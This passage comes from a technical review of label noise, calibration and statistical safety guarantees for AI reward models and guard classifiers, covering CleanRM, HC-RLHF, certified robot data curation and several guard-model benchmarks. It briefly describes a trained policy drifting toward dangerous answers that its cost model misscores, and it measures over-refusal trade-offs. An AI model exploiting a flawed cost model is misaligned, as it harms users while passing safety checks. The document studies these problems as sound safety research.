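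Suppose raters flag 40% of the answers on some topic, but 60% of similar answers in the clean set are unsafe. Correcting for a miss rate of one third and no false alarms raises the average recovered label from 0.40 to 0.60, which matches the clean set. Correcting for a miss rate of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 gives the same average. Pan and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true rates, but the proof assumes that the recovered labels match the clean ones separately among truly unsafe and truly safe items, which this kind of clean set cannot establish.

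Fortunately, the ambiguity matters little for training. CleanRM uses the same loss correction as Natarajan and colleagues, with each item's own rates, and the corrected loss can be rewritten as

$$\hat r\,\ell_U + (1-\hat r)\,\ell_S.$$

The rates affect the loss only through the recovered label, so both explanations lead to the same average loss. To learn how many hazards the raters miss, a developer also needs the raters' own labels on the clean items. CleanRM does not use these labels, although an expert audit would normally produce them.

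The next table gives R² on test items with uncorrupted labels. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | R² on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one global noise rate | 0.689 |
| GLC, which estimates fixed rates for each class from the clean labels | 0.702 |
| CleanRM's rates with an older correction, applied to predictions instead of the loss | 0.735 |
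| SelectiveRM, which uses no clean labels | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best competitor that uses clean labels | 0.771 |
| CleanRM in full | 0.803 |

Most of the gain over a single global noise rate comes from letting the rates vary between items. This is strong evidence that a constant-rate correction fails when noise varies, at least for noise of this kind. The clean labels seem to matter less, since SelectiveRM, an earlier method from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), came within 0.034 of CleanRM without using any. In another test, with an average noise rate of 20%, CleanRM's R² stayed above 0.80 when it had only a fifth of the clean set, which is about 1% of the training data.

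CleanRM reached an R² of 0.776 with the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1, while an uncorrected model built on the 70-billion-parameter version reached 0.673, so using a larger network did not make up for the lack of correction.

R² is a poor measure of safety, though, because it weights both kinds of error equally. Scoring an unsafe answer 0.3 adds as much squared error as scoring a safe answer 0.7, so two models with the same R² could have very different miss rates. The ranking also depends on the measure, and five of the competing methods beat CleanRM on average absolute error.

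The test set also had a far higher share of unsafe items than ordinary traffic. R² is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the labels, so the published figures imply a variance of about 0.248, which means close to half of the items were unsafe. The experiment therefore could not test how sensitive the correction is to a wrong false-alarm rate when hazards are rare.

### From better labels to safer chatbots

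Pan and colleagues also trained chatbots against the resulting models, which is closer to what a developer cares about. They then used another language model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, to judge whether the chatbots' answers to three sets of adversarial prompts were safe. The results for the chatbot Qwen3-8B were as follows.

| Share of answers judged safe | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
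| HarmBench (2,000 jailbreak prompts) | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| FFT (prompts that seek toxic answers) | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| DAN (jailbreaks collected from online communities) | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |

On HarmBench, unsafe answers fell from about 34% to 21%. A second chatbot, LLaMA3.1-8B, improved by a similar amount, from 0.522 to 0.696. So the correction also made the chatbots' answers safer. But about a fifth of the HarmBench answers were still unsafe, and it is unclear how much of that is due to the remaining label noise, because the comparison includes no chatbot trained on uncorrupted labels.

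The scores also don't account for over-refusal. The judge is told to count every refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would score 1.0. A reward model that raised more false alarms could have produced some of this improvement by making the chatbot refuse more often.

The "clean" labels are the dataset's original labels, which also contain mistakes. Zhu and colleagues estimated error rates of 4–7% for two closely related datasets. If the original annotators overlooked a hazard in an example, its "clean" label is "safe", and CleanRM scores better for reproducing that mistake. The experiment measures how well a method removes artificial errors from labels that already had real ones.

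### A margin on the average cost

Another form of protection makes the limit stricter without changing the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical margin to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF trains its cost model $C$ only on comparisons, then splits the prompts into one set for choosing a policy and another for testing it.

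While choosing the policy, HC-RLHF requires

$$\text{mean}(C) + K\cdot\text{sd}(C) \le \tau,$$

where τ is the permitted average cost and sd is the standard deviation of the costs. The multiplier $K$ comes from the formula for an upper confidence bound but is deliberately inflated. Training tries many versions of the policy on the same prompts, and some will look safe by luck. For a batch of 128 answers and a safety set of 4,000 prompts, the published settings make $K$ about 0.50. If the costs have a standard deviation of 4, the policy has to keep its average cost about 2 below the threshold.

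The finished policy then answers the prompts in the safety set, which played no part in training. HC-RLHF calculates a 90% upper confidence bound on the average cost,

$$\text{mean}(C)+t\,\frac{\text{sd}(C)}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of test answers and $t$ is about 1.28. With 4,000 answers and a standard deviation of 4, the bound is only 0.08 above the sample average. If it is at or below τ, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model. This version of the bound assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution, which is reasonable with thousands of answers. A version without that assumption needs costs to stay within a known range. If that range were 40 points wide, the margin would grow from 0.08 to 0.68.

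HC-RLHF is meant to have at most a 10% chance of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds τ. It returned no such policy in 30 trials with a small chatbot. That is just enough to support the 10% limit, because 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. But every policy passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. The large safety margin used during training may be the main reason for these results.

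In a separate comparison, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. Each method had only one trial per threshold. An AI judge also compared answers to 100 prompts from chatbots based on LLaMA3.2-3B, one trained with each method. It found HC-RLHF's answer more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times, with 25 ties. Two equally harmless chatbots would produce a split this uneven by chance about 6% of the time. HC-RLHF's advantage in helpfulness was clearer, with 55 wins and 30 losses, so the extra caution did not obviously make its answers less useful.

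### What the confidence bound leaves out

The bound covers one source of uncertainty, the luck of which prompts and answers end up in the safety set. If $C^*$ is the cost that correct labels would imply, the true average cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[C^*] = \mathbb{E}[C] + \mathbb{E}[C^*-C].$$

HC-RLHF bounds the first term on the right. The second term is the cost model's average error, including errors learned from wrong labels, and collecting more test prompts does not reduce it.

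Suppose a policy has an average cost of −0.30 according to the cost model, with a standard deviation of 4. On 4,000 answers the upper bound is −0.22, so the policy passes a threshold of zero. If 5% of its answers contain a hazard that the cost model scores 11 points too low, the true average is +0.25, which is above the threshold. With 400,000 test answers, the bound would tighten to −0.29 and the policy would pass by a wider margin.

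The 30 trials could not detect such a problem, because they defined an unsafe policy by its average score from a learned cost model, and these models can be wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives examples in which the Safe RLHF cost model's scores diverge widely from expert judgement, partly because the model penalises certain terms whatever the context. Those examples are false alarms, which would make a policy look less safe than it is. Missed harms would make it look safer, and an average score can hide both kinds of error.

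Another weakness is that comparisons alone do not determine the zero point of the scores. Subtracting 5 from every score would leave the comparisons unchanged but could turn a failing policy into a passing one.

The guarantee also assumes users will send the same mix of prompts as in the safety set. The paper acknowledges that harmful prompts may become more common, or users may rephrase them to evade detection. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists a successor, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. That would help against a policy that offsets a few terrible answers with many harmless ones, if the cost model recognises the terrible ones.

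### Auditing the training data

A certificate based directly on human labels would not rely on a cost model's scores. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) presents one for robots that learn only from recorded episodes. An episode is unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget of 20 or 25, depending on the task.

The method first trains a network on 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips, each labeled with which clip is safer. It then scores the safety of every recorded episode by averaging the network's output over the episode's states, and ranks the episodes by score. An auditor labels 200 randomly chosen episodes only by whether they went over budget. The method uses these labels to limit how far down the ranking it can select episodes, and the robot learns by imitating the selected ones.

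Learn then Test sets the cut-off by testing candidates in a fixed order. The first candidate keeps the top 15% of episodes, and later ones keep more. For each, the test calculates how likely the audit would be to find so few unsafe episodes if more than a share α of the selected episodes were unsafe. If that probability is at most δ, the candidate passes and the method tests the next one. Haroon and Fleming used α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1.

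About 30 of the 200 audited episodes fall in the top 15%. In a large collection, the selection passes only if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. Certifying a limit of 25% therefore requires an unsafe rate of about 13% or less among those 30 episodes.

If even the first candidate fails, the method certifies nothing and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. The resulting policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks. Having the robot imitate only episodes known to be safe also succeeded on 12, but that requires a label on every episode. The method issued certificates for only four of the tasks, so eight of its 12 successes came without a guarantee.

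The comparisons added less than one might expect, since a classifier trained on the 200 yes-or-no labels alone kept 11 tasks within budget. But labels used to train a classifier can't also provide an independent check on it. Haroon and Fleming's method keeps training and checking separate.

δ limits the chance that the audit issues a false certificate. It is also easy to misread as a limit on the chance that an issued certificate is false. Haroon and Fleming repeated the audit thousands of times with fresh samples to measure both chances.

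| Task | Audits that gave a certificate | Certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 100% |

In every row, false certificates make up less than 10% of all audits, which is consistent with the guarantee. In PointGoal2 and Ant, though, the best available selection was always more than 25% unsafe, so an audit could pass only with an unusually lucky sample. Haroon and Fleming propose accompanying each certificate with an estimate of how often the procedure would certify. This is a good safeguard, and it is most needed when a developer repeats audits until one passes.

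The certificate covers only the training data, not the policy trained on it. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, yet the robot that imitated them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Checking the policy requires running it. Haroon and Fleming ran each trained policy for 2,000 further episodes and could confirm an average cost within budget on ten of the 15 tasks.

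### Flipped comparisons and wrong audit labels

Haroon and Fleming also corrupted the comparisons. When they flipped 30% of them, the share of selected episodes that were truly safe fell by 5 to 14 percentage points on the navigation tasks and by 38 points on Swimmer. The rate of false certificates reached the 10% limit once but never exceeded it. A simulated labeller that erred mainly on close comparisons, with error rates of 5–15%, gave a similar result.

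The certificates remained valid because the comparisons only rank the episodes. If the ranking is poor, more unsafe episodes enter the selection, the audit finds them, and the method more often refuses to certify. On one task, flipping 5% of the comparisons even raised the certification rate from 46% to 77%, perhaps by preventing the network from fitting its training data too closely.

The audit labels have no such check behind them, and in these experiments they came from the simulator's exact costs. Suppose instead that a person misses 20% of the unsafe episodes and raises no false alarms. If $u$ is the share of selected episodes that are truly unsafe, the auditor labels only $0.8u$ as unsafe. The test then limits $0.8u$ to 25%, so $u$ can be as high as

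$$\frac{0.25}{0.8} = 31\%.$$

The next table extends this to other miss rates. Its last column gives the chance that a selection just over 25% unsafe passes the first test when 30 of its episodes are audited.

| Auditor's miss rate | True unsafe share behind a certified 25% | Chance of passing just above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% |
| 10% | 28% | 16% |
| 20% | 31% | 26% |
| 40% | 42% | 52% |
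| 50% | 50% | 68% |

Whether the difference between 25% and 31% matters depends on the learner. Haroon and Fleming's robots imitate the average behaviour in the data, and they stayed within budget on 22 of 24 selections certified at the looser limit of 40%. The Constrained Decision Transformer instead aims for high-reward behaviour, which is often unsafe. On PointGoal1, its average cost was 6.8 when 24% of the selected episodes were unsafe and 53.5 when 30% were, against a budget of 25. The selections also differed in size, so the extra unsafe episodes may not explain the whole increase.

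A developer who knew the miss rate could compensate by testing at α = 0.20 instead of 0.25. The first selection would then pass with at most two unsafe episodes out of 30, instead of four, and the method would issue fewer certificates. The estimate of the miss rate should err on the high side, because underestimating it brings back the original problem, while overestimating it means losing some certificates.

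*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that noisy calibration labels typically make conformal prediction err towards caution. An auditor who only misses hazards always errs towards too little caution. For general label errors, *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) derives the gap between the promised and actual chance that a predicted set includes the true label. Caution is guaranteed only under further assumptions about how the errors arise.

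### Errors that cluster

The 31% figure is optimistic because it is based on the assumption that the auditor is equally likely to miss any unsafe episode. In practice, the people who compare clips and those who audit episodes will probably overlook the same hazards. Episodes with these hazards then get high safety scores, enter the selection and pass the audit.

Suppose a quarter of unsafe episodes involve a subtle hazard. The auditor misses 65% of these and 5% of the obvious ones, which is still 20% overall. If the ranking excludes 90% of the obvious hazards but only 40% of the subtle ones, two thirds of the unsafe episodes left in the selection are subtle, and the auditor misses 45% of all the unsafe episodes left. A selection certified as 25% unsafe can then be 45% unsafe. Estimating the miss rate from randomly chosen episodes would not reveal this, because subtle hazards make up a smaller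 share of unsafe episodes there than in the selection.

CleanRM's simulation comes closest to this situation because its error rates depend on the item. But the errors depend on a trained model's score, and CleanRM estimates them with a similar kind of network. Human errors may depend on factors that such a network does not represent, such as whether the rater knows about infant botulism. Chong and colleagues found human errors harder to detect than artificial label flips, so CleanRM's advantage may shrink on real labels. The same limitation affects corrections to conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the correct threshold from noisy labels when the noise level is known, but assumes that errors do not depend on the input among inputs of the same true class.

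Errors also cluster by person. If one auditor labels all 200 episodes, the exact test accounts for random variation in which episodes were sampled, but not for the choice of auditor. According to the table above, an auditor who misses 10% of unsafe episodes could certify a selection that is 28% unsafe, while one who misses half of them could issue the same certificate for a selection that is 50% unsafe. Labeling more episodes would not help, but adding a second auditor might, if the two miss different kinds of unsafe episodes.

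The robot tasks would allow a much better experiment. People could watch recordings of the simulated episodes and label which went over budget, and researchers could compare their labels with the simulator's exact costs. I expect many errors near the budget, since few viewers could tell a total cost of 24 from one of 26 over a thousand steps. Researchers could then run the certification on those labels to measure how often it approves selections that break its own limit.

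## Benchmark measurements of calibration and of the miss and false-alarm trade-off

The reference labels in benchmarks of guard classifiers come from people or AI models, so they are not certain, as labels in a simulation are. But the benchmarks test finished products on realistic text. They can show whether a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance that an item is unsafe, and how many extra false alarms come with catching more hazards.

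### Measuring calibration

The usual method sorts items into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its items that are unsafe. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share unsafe}_b-\text{average score}_b\,\big|.$$

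Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers score about 0.02 and 4% of them are unsafe, while the other 100 score about 0.80 and 60% are unsafe. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.038.

Many studies use a variant of expected calibration error (ECE), described in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022), that compares a model's confidence in its verdict with its accuracy. A score of 0.05 for "unsafe" then counts as 95% confidence in "safe" and shares a bin with scores of 0.95, so errors at the two ends can cancel. If 10 of 100 answers scored 0.05 are unsafe, and so are all of 100 answers scored 0.95, then 190 of the 200 verdicts are right. Accuracy matches the 95% confidence and the ECE is zero, although the low-scored answers are unsafe twice as often as predicted.

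Two other measures penalise confident mistakes more. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average logistic loss. An unsafe item's loss is 0.69 if it scores 0.5 and 6.9 if it scores 0.001. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) also counts the share of items that a classifier gets wrong with over 90% confidence. This share suits a cautious threshold well. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.091, so every hazard the classifier misses counts towards the share.

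### A good average with bad low scores

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, show how little a low ECE guarantees about the items that a threshold passes. If the threshold is $\tau$, the average calibration error over all items is $E$, and a share $q$ of items score below the threshold, then

$$\text{share of passed items that are unsafe}\;\le\;\tau+\frac{E}{q}.$$

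When few items pass, $q$ is small, so the error among the passed items can be large even if the average error is tiny. In ordinary traffic most items pass, but hazards are so rare that a small absolute error still matters. Suppose a guard passes 97,000 of 100,000 answers with an average score of 0.001, and 1.1% of them are unsafe. If its other scores are perfectly calibrated, its ECE is just under 0.01, which looks excellent. But the passed answers contain 1,067 hazards instead of the predicted 97, so at a base rate of 2% the guard has missed more than half of all hazards.

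*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes cutoff calibration error, which measures the largest error accumulated over any range of scores and so does not depend on a choice of bins. But it cannot exceed the ECE, so here it would also be below 0.01. A developer who wants to measure misses has to label a sample of low-scored items and count the hazards.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. One that gave every item a score equal to the base rate would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not distinguish between any two items.

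### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds by a constant $T$. The developer chooses the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled items. A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With $T=3$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.01 becomes 0.18.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted a temperature to each of six general-purpose language models acting as moderators. All were overconfident, with best-fit temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, and rescaling their scores reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu notes that rescaling changed no verdicts, but this holds only for a threshold of one half. With $T=3$ and a threshold of 0.091, an answer with a raw score of 0.01 passes before rescaling but is flagged after it. With $T=9$, rescaling raises a raw score of about one in a billion to the 0.091 threshold.

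Temperature scaling also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct for unsafe content being rarer in ordinary traffic than in Hu's test set, which is half unsafe. That correction requires shifting the log-odds as well as shrinking them.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. If four equal groups of items, in order of score, are 1%, 5%, 3% and 20% unsafe, it merges the middle two into one step at 4%. This can correct the low scores without changing the high ones, but it needs many labels at the low end. If none of the 100 lowest-scored items is unsafe, it gives them all a probability of zero, although the true rate could be up to 3%.

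The best method for correcting calibration varies with the task. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), temperature scaling worked better for judging responses, while contextual calibration usually worked better for judging prompts. Contextual calibration measures a guard model's bias on an input with no content and removes that bias from real verdicts.

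### Scores of current guard classifiers

Hu's benchmark, which has about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, shows that an average can obscure large differences. The table gives results for five of the models, most of them small and a few years old.

| Model | Misses | False alarms | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 85% | 0.368 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8% | 27% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9% | 19% | 0.126 |
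| GPT-4.1-mini | 25% | 6% | 0.146 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54% | 10% | 0.127 |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have almost the same ECE, but OLMo misses six times as many hazards. Hu also calculates the error separately for harmful and benign items, and OLMo's rises to 0.310 on harmful items. These separate figures help locate confident mistakes, but they don't test calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong with 90% confidence about every harmful item it scores 0.1.

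Hu finds that OLMo can be the best choice when harmful content is rare. At a base rate of 2%, these figures make it better than Qwen2.5-32B unless a miss is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But GPT-4.1-mini, which Hu tested only for reference, makes fewer errors of both kinds than OLMo, so OLMo is never the best of the five.

Four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average, and were better calibrated. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

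Lek and colleagues compare existing guards with their own, LLaDA-Guard. Most guards read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. Its score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and the logistic function converts that score into a probability. Making the guard account for the whole text is meant to make it rely less on a few alarming words.

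The next table shows F1, which combines precision and recall, over six datasets. The calibration measures also cover a seventh dataset, which has only harmless prompts. For model families with several sizes, the table shows the size with the lowest ECE.

| Guard | F1 | ECE | Brier score (mean squared error) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
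| NemoGuard 8B | 83.2 | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 82.3 | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 74.6 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.40 |

Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, but it had the highest ECE in the table and made substantially more high-confidence errors than LLaDA-Guard. Llama Guard 4 had an ordinary ECE but a very high NLL, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by scoring every item 0.5. A few extremely confident mistakes can raise NLL that much.

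Without the harmless prompts, LLaDA-Guard's average ECE is 0.077, modestly lower than WildGuard's 0.088. On BeaverTails, all three sizes of Qwen3Guard had a lower ECE than LLaDA-Guard.

These figures also depend heavily on how researchers extract the scores. For the smallest Qwen3Guard, Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 0.105 on BeaverTails and 0.288 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.021 and 0.045 for the same model and datasets. Lek and colleagues used a strict mode that treats borderline content as unsafe, which may explain part of the difference. Developers should therefore measure calibration in the configuration they will use.

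### A threshold that did not transfer

Pham and colleagues tested whether a threshold chosen on one kind of input still works on another. They fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent using tools.

Their training loss includes a term called asymmetric calibration. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its verdict on one version of a case, and $r$ the average probability that it gives the correct label on other versions of the same case. The term is

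$$0.2\,\max(0,\,c-r-0.05)^2+0.1\,\max(0,\,r-c-0.05)^2,$$

so overconfidence costs twice as much as equal underconfidence. This asymmetry does not favour caution about hazards. Wrongly passing a hazard with 95% confidence and wrongly blocking a harmless item with 95% confidence cost the same.

The guard decides an item if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person or a stronger model. Pham and colleagues used development data to choose the threshold with the best F1 among those that let the guard decide at least 80% of items. They then applied it to three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies.

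| Benchmark | Decided without asymmetric calibration | Decided with it | F1 on decided items, without | F1 on decided items, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agents using tools) | 34% | 73% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agents and a stated policy) | 42% | 78% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench (conversations and a stated policy) | 41% | 76% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

A developer who had planned to review 20% of items would have had to review 58–66% without the calibration term and 22–27% with it. The calibrated guard's lower F1 is not necessarily a fault, because that guard also decides harder items. But the comparison doesn't show which version misses more hazards, which would require comparing misses at the same coverage.

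Temperature scaling reduced calibration error less than the asymmetric term did. Across the three benchmarks, the average ECE was 0.30 with no calibration, 0.18 with a temperature fitted to the development data and 0.08 with the asymmetric term. This suggests that overconfidence varies with the type of input, so a single temperature cannot correct it everywhere.

### How often risk budgets held

Messoudi and Mansar cap the share of passed items that are unsafe. They tested specialised classifiers, as well as models that return a score instead of text, on six datasets, four about safety and two about filtering documents for relevance. They tested 47 combinations of model and dataset at six caps from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings.

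They compared three ways to choose the threshold. The naive rule sets it equal to the budget, as if the scores were perfectly calibrated. The empirical rule picks the most permissive threshold that meets the budget on a labelled sample. The third, Learn then Test, allows at most a 10% chance of certifying a threshold that breaks the budget.

| Rule | Settings with a measurable result | Over budget on test data | Average excess (percentage points) | Worst excess (percentage points) |
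|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The empirical rule exceeds the budget most often, but only slightly, because it is designed to reach the limit on its sample. The naive rule can exceed the budget by a very large margin. Learn then Test's guarantee held largely because it certified nothing in 129 settings. At a 5% budget, it certified only 10 of 47 combinations, and none of the 10 exceeded the budget.

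The naive rule was inefficient even when the model was well calibrated. On one moderation dataset, the model Jev had an ECE of only 0.034. With a 15% risk budget, the naive rule passed 69% of the safe items, and 3.3% of everything it passed was unsafe. Learn then Test passed 97% of the safe items at a risk of 12.8%. The naive rule was stricter than the budget required because it limits the risk of each item, while the budget limits only the average risk.

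This difference can also let the guard pass items that are probably unsafe. If 900 passed items each have a 1% chance of being unsafe, the guard could pass another 200 with a 75% chance each and still meet a 15% budget. The cost-minimising threshold would block those 200 items whenever misses are at least as bad as false alarms.

A cap of this kind also means little when hazards are rare, unless it is far below their base rate. In the four safety datasets, 44–67% of test items were unsafe. If only 2% were unsafe, a guard that passed everything would meet a 5% cap while missing every hazard. Certifying a 0.2% cap at the same confidence takes about 1,150 passed items with no hazards among them.

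### The trade-off for robot instructions

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, measured the trade-off between misses and false alarms for models that turn written instructions into a robot's movements. These models cannot refuse, so a guard has to screen the instruction first. Karne and Balaji took simulated kitchen tasks that are harmless in themselves and added a reason to each request. The harmful reasons implied the harm, stated it as a fact or announced it as the goal, and each of these three versions had a harmless counterpart of similar length.

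One robot model, π0.5, completed the task in at least 95% of runs, whatever the reason for the task. When the guards' thresholds were set on ordinary chat prompts, 87–95% of runs with implied harm "leaked", meaning that the robot completed the harmful request and the guard did not flag it. Human annotators recognised the harmful intent in 82% of the implied-harm instructions, so ambiguity alone does not explain the guards' failure.

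Karne and Balaji then reset the thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions from another dataset. With the new thresholds, blunt requests leaked in at most 3% of runs. The next table gives the leak rate for implied harm, with 95% intervals where the study reports them.

| Guard | Flags 1 of 71 (1.4%) | Flags 2 of 71 (2.8%) | Flags 7 of 71 (9.9%) | Harmless counterparts flagged at 9.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
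| Llama Guard 3 | 75% (55–87%) | 70% | 62% | 2 of 51 |
| WildGuard | 58% (25–75%) | 50% | 13% | 5 of 51 |
| Qwen3Guard | 90% (44–98%) | 61% | 33% | 13 of 51 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 81% (41–98%) | 73% | 36% | 0 of 51 |

The intervals are wide because one or two high-scoring harmless instructions determine each threshold. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, since flagging one of 71 harmless instructions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and flagging seven is compatible with a rate from 4% to 19%. The Qwen3Guard setting that allowed the most false alarms flagged 25% of the harmless counterparts, rather than 10%.

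Accepting more false alarms helps some guards much more than others. If 1% of instructions carry an implied harm, raising the false-alarm rate from 2.8% to 9.9% adds about 19 false alarms for each additional harm that WildGuard catches, and about 87 for each one that Llama Guard 3 catches. At the 9.9% rate, WildGuard performs about as well as the human annotators, who missed 18% of the implied harms and saw harm in 10% of the harmless counterparts.

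Chatbots that refuse prompts themselves face a similar trade-off. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) tested five models on about 12,000 Arabic prompts. Raising the required refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 95% increased the refusal rate on benign prompts by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points, and no tested version of one model reached 95%. The AI judge that identified refusals agreed with human verdicts on 88.7% of a sample, so its errors could exceed the five-point difference between the two required rates.

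### Calibration when raters split

All these measurements treat the reference label as the truth. Baan and colleagues object that this makes no sense when the label is a majority vote among people who disagree. They used a dataset in which 100 people had judged how the sentences in each pair relate. A model that predicted the exact split of votes on every item had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary classifier. Its top answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was about 75% because it correctly reported the disagreement, and ECE counts that gap as error.

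Their alternative compares the predicted probabilities with the distribution of votes on each item. For a yes-or-no safety label, this is the distance between the predicted probability of "unsafe" and the share of raters who said "unsafe". Temperature scaling cut the ordinary classifier's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but it reduced the average distance from the votes only from 0.26 to 0.22.

Leznik (2026) makes a smaller change in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, keeping the bins of the ECE but replacing the share of unsafe labels in each bin with the average vote share. If three in ten raters flag each item in a bin and the model predicts 0.3 for every item, the SMECE is zero, while the ECE against majority labels is 0.3 and would not shrink with more data. Averaging within bins can still hide errors. A model that predicts 0.3 for two items with vote shares of 0.1 and 0.5 also gets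 an SMECE of zero.

The problem comes more from the majority vote than from the ECE. If each reference label came from one randomly chosen rater, a model that predicted the vote shares would have an ECE near zero on a large test set.

Estimating the spread of votes takes many raters. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying comments with five labels each, notes that even a model that knew the annotators perfectly could not match five sampled labels exactly. If 30% of all raters would flag a comment, the share among five of them differs from 30% by 17 percentage points on average. The study found that a correction with only 12 parameters recovered most of the distribution of votes. Additional training on that distribution reduced the average distance only from 0.233 to 0.228.

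Baan and colleagues are right that a majority label is a poor target for calibration. But a vote share, like any soft label, measures how many people object rather than how likely harm is. A benchmark therefore needs expert labels for factual hazards and many raters for matters of taste.

### From guard classifiers to cost models

Training moves a policy towards answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, and good calibration at the start does not prevent this. Suppose a cost model gives a score of 0.05 to 1,000 answers, of which 950 are harmless recipes and 50 are fluent but dangerous medical advice. The score is perfectly calibrated, because 5% of the answers are dangerous. If the medical advice gets a higher reward than the recipes, the policy will produce more of it, and soon half of the answers with this score may be dangerous. Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression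 can separate the two kinds of answer, because they have the same score.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. A reward model that cannot represent people's judgements exactly will fit best where its training data lie. As the policy's outputs move away from those data, the same fit is generally no longer the best one for the new outputs, even if the model was trained on unlimited data from the original policy. The same argument applies to a cost model.

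*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports one encouraging counterexample. A small language model learned to answer questions, and its reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that its answer was correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers per run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. But the questions had an answer key, and the model's only task was to answer correctly. A policy under a cost constraint is also trained to maximize a separate reward, so it gains whenever it finds hazardous behavior that increases that reward and that the cost model scores as safe. I expect calibration to fail sooner in that case.

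The ranking of guards in these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of which would make the best cost model. The measurement methods are more transferable, provided that developers apply them to the current policy's answers. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does something similar for a model that proposes experiments. Between rounds of training, the paper runs some of the proposals that a predictor rates highest and adds the real results to the predictor's records.

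The equivalent for a cost model is to label the current policy's answers that have a low cost score and a high reward. If 300 such answers, chosen at random, contain no hazards, the true share of hazardous answers is below 1% with 95% confidence. Raters' misses loosen that limit, as they do the certificates for robot training data.

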